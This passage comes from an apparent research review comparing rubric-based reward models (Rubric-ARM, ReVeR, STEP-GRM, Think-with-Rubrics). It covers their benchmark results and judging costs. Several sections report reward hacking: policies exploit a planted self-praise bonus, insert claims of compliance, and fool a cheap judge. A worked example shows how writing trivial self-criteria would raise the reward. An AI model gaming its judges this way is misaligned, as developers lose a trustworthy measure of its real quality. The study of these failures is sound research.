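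Code protects only the criteria that a program can check. If an answer calls itself balanced and empathetic, the judge still has to assess that claim by reading. A judge that only reads doesn't always lead to this behaviour, since Rubric-RM also only reads and its policy made one explicit claim on IFEval. The contribution of code is uncertain because ReVeR differs from Rubric-ARM in other ways too, and the paper doesn't train a policy with ReVeR's judge without its programs.

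Xu and colleagues found no such decline in their own GRPO experiment with Rubric-ARM. Under IFEval's strict scoring, the share of prompts for which the policy followed every instruction rose from 72.5% to 76.2%. Tianci Liu and Haoyu Wang, who built ReVeR, also worked on Rubric-ARM, so a careless re-run of a rival's system is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Differences in prompts, settings or training length could all matter.

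There is some evidence that short training runs can miss reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known weakness by adding 0.5 to its score whenever an answer contained self-praise. On instruction-following data, the policy began to exploit this bonus at around step 478, so a developer who stopped the run at step 400 would have seen little wrong. The policy exploited a bonus for particular words earlier, at around step 116. Self-praise may have taken longer because, early in training, it was less common in good answers than in bad ones.

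The finished policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, compared with 33.3 for one trained without the bonus, but it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 against 8.5). Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may share the preferences the policy had learned to satisfy. The same explanation would fit the Rubric-ARM policy.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a case in which nobody planted the weakness. The researchers searched a policy's answers for claims of correctness or compliance, then had a judge regrade the answers containing them, with instructions not to reward such claims alone. The rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new prompt was stricter overall, since it also required the judge to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met.

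### STEP-GRM and a scalar model

Chen and colleagues used STEP-GRM to choose DPO pairs for the same Qwen policy. Each score below is the average of one result from Arena-Hard and two from AlpacaEval, another benchmark in which a judge model compares answers.

| Source of the DPO pairs | Average |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 40.3 |
| Prompted judge model | 37.7 |
| STEP-GRM, 4 billion parameters | 46.9 |
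| Skywork-Reward, scalar | 47.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 47.1 |
| STEP-GRM, 8 billion parameters | 48.8 |

The scalar model, which dates from 2024 and writes nothing, yields a gain of 6.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the larger STEP-GRM. Most of the benefit for general chat therefore doesn't depend on written criteria, so a developer with a small budget could reasonably start with a scalar model.

Rubrics seem to help more when the user has set explicit requirements. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, DPO with Skywork lowered strict accuracy on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, from 72.5% to 68.0%, while DPO with Rubric-ARM raised it to 76.0%.

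These results are also evidence against a close link between preference accuracy and policy quality. Chen and colleagues measured an average score on RewardBench and RM-Bench of 72.2 for Rubric-ARM and 81.5 for the larger STEP-GRM. Yet the DPO policy that Xu and colleagues trained with Rubric-ARM averages 49.1 on the three scores used above, about the same as STEP-GRM's 48.8.

STEP-GRM's supervision of individual criteria might make its judgments harder to exploit during reinforcement learning, but Chen and colleagues tested only DPO.

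Xu and colleagues used RM-R1 as the reward in GRPO. The policy's average score across instruction following and AlpacaEval rose from 46.8 to 52.3, compared with 55.4 for the policy trained with Rubric-ARM. The RM-R1 policy gained 19.7 points on ordinary AlpacaEval but only 6.5 on the version that controls for length. The Rubric-ARM policy gained 22.7 and 8.6 points, respectively. Both policies probably learned to write longer answers as well as better ones.

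### When the policy writes its own criteria

In Compute as Teacher, a frozen copy of the policy writes the criteria, so training can't change them. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the policy write a rubric and then an answer in one output, and rewards it partly for meeting its own criteria. The easiest way to earn that part of the reward is to write criteria that any answer would meet, such as "is written in sentences".

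The method has three safeguards. A separate 8-billion-parameter model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The answer must also satisfy a "golden" rubric from an existing dataset, although a language model wrote these rubrics too. Finally, a format reward is highest for ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. The total reward is

$$R=0.3\,G+0.5\,S+0.2\,F$$

where *G* is the score under the golden rubric, *S* is the score under the policy's own rubric, and *F* is the format reward.

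Under these weights, a policy can cheat by writing trivial criteria. Suppose it writes ten demanding criteria and its answer scores 0.7 under both rubrics. Its reward is 0.21 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.76. If it writes ten trivial criteria instead and its answer gets worse, with *S* = 1 and *G* = 0.5, its reward is 0.15 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.85. The demanding rubric would earn a higher reward only if the trivial one lowered *G* by more than 0.5.

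The experiments didn't show such a collapse. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with different rewards, keeping the format reward whenever the policy wrote a rubric. The table shows average instruction-following scores, results on EvalAgent (open-ended tasks with expert criteria), and the RewardBench 2 accuracy of a separate judge that used the policy's rubrics.

| Reward | Instructions | EvalAgent | Judge's accuracy |
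|---|---|---|---|
| Golden rubric, policy writes no rubric | 54.0 | 40.0 | not applicable |
| Golden rubric only | 56.8 | 47.8 | 74.6 |
| Own rubric only | 57.2 | 43.0 | 68.1 |
| Both | 57.9 | 50.1 | 73.6 |

Writing a rubric first helped, and used fewer tokens than free-form reasoning (231 compared with 401). Even the policy rewarded only under its own rubric improved at following instructions. But its rubrics became worse for judging other models' answers. With them, the judge scored below the 71.3% it reached with the untrained model's rubrics. Yu and colleagues conclude that these rubrics work more as cues for the policy's own writing than as general standards.

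They also credit the own-rubric reward with making answers more consistent with the policy's criteria. Their results give little support for this, because consistency on IFEval rose from 58.9 to 69.0 with that reward alone and to 68.7 with the golden rubric alone.

Removing the preference for ten criteria cut the average number of criteria on EvalAgent from 8.3 to 4.5 and lowered the score from 50.1 to 45.6. Without this preference, the policy tended to merge several requirements into one coarse criterion, which made the reward less informative. The best results came after only about 90 steps of reinforcement learning, so trivial criteria might still appear in a longer run.

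### What the judging costs

ReVeR's median rubric is about 2,000 tokens long and its median judgment about 3,100. At these lengths, choosing the best of sixteen answers takes around 51,600 tokens for one rubric and sixteen judgments.

In the GRPO experiment, six answers to each of 21,627 prompts required about 130,000 judgments. At the same lengths, the rubrics and judgments would total roughly 446 million tokens. The policy's answers were limited to 2,048 tokens each, so they totaled at most 266 million tokens, and probably far fewer. The reward model therefore generated more tokens than the policy it was training, although it is the smaller model. DPO needed more judgments per prompt, sixteen instead of six, but developers can run those before training so that they don't slow it down.

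Systems also differ in speed. Xu and colleagues timed reward models on 100 examples. Rubric-ARM took 34 seconds, while the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 with the rubric prompt took 260 seconds.

In the RM-R1 paper, Chen and colleagues argue that good scheduling can avoid most of the delay from scoring. While the reward model scores one batch of answers, the policy can write the next. Each step then takes the longer of the writing and scoring times, instead of their sum. If each takes 60 seconds, a step falls from 120 seconds to 60. They say the two times are often similar on complex tasks, but they don't measure the saving.

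The argument fails when scoring takes much longer than writing. If scoring takes 180 seconds, a step still takes 180 seconds, three times as long as with a scalar model that scores almost instantly. Overlapping also requires enough spare hardware to run both models at once. It hides the delay but doesn't reduce the computation. The policy must write each new batch before it has learned from the previous one, so its training data is always slightly out of date. Overlapping also doesn't shorten the wait for a user who wants the best of sixteen answers, because the system can't reply until it has scored them.

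Saving money on the judge can make the trained policy worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used existing rubrics to train the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with each of two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. They had three stronger models check the criteria that each judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share of GPT-4o-mini's new passes that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, while GPT-OSS-120B's share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the cheaper judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving at the end of training.

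But the stronger judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubrics. Judges using the rubrics preferred the policy trained with it, while judges without them preferred the original model. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained policy's answers covered more of the required content but were less accurate, less relevant and less concise.
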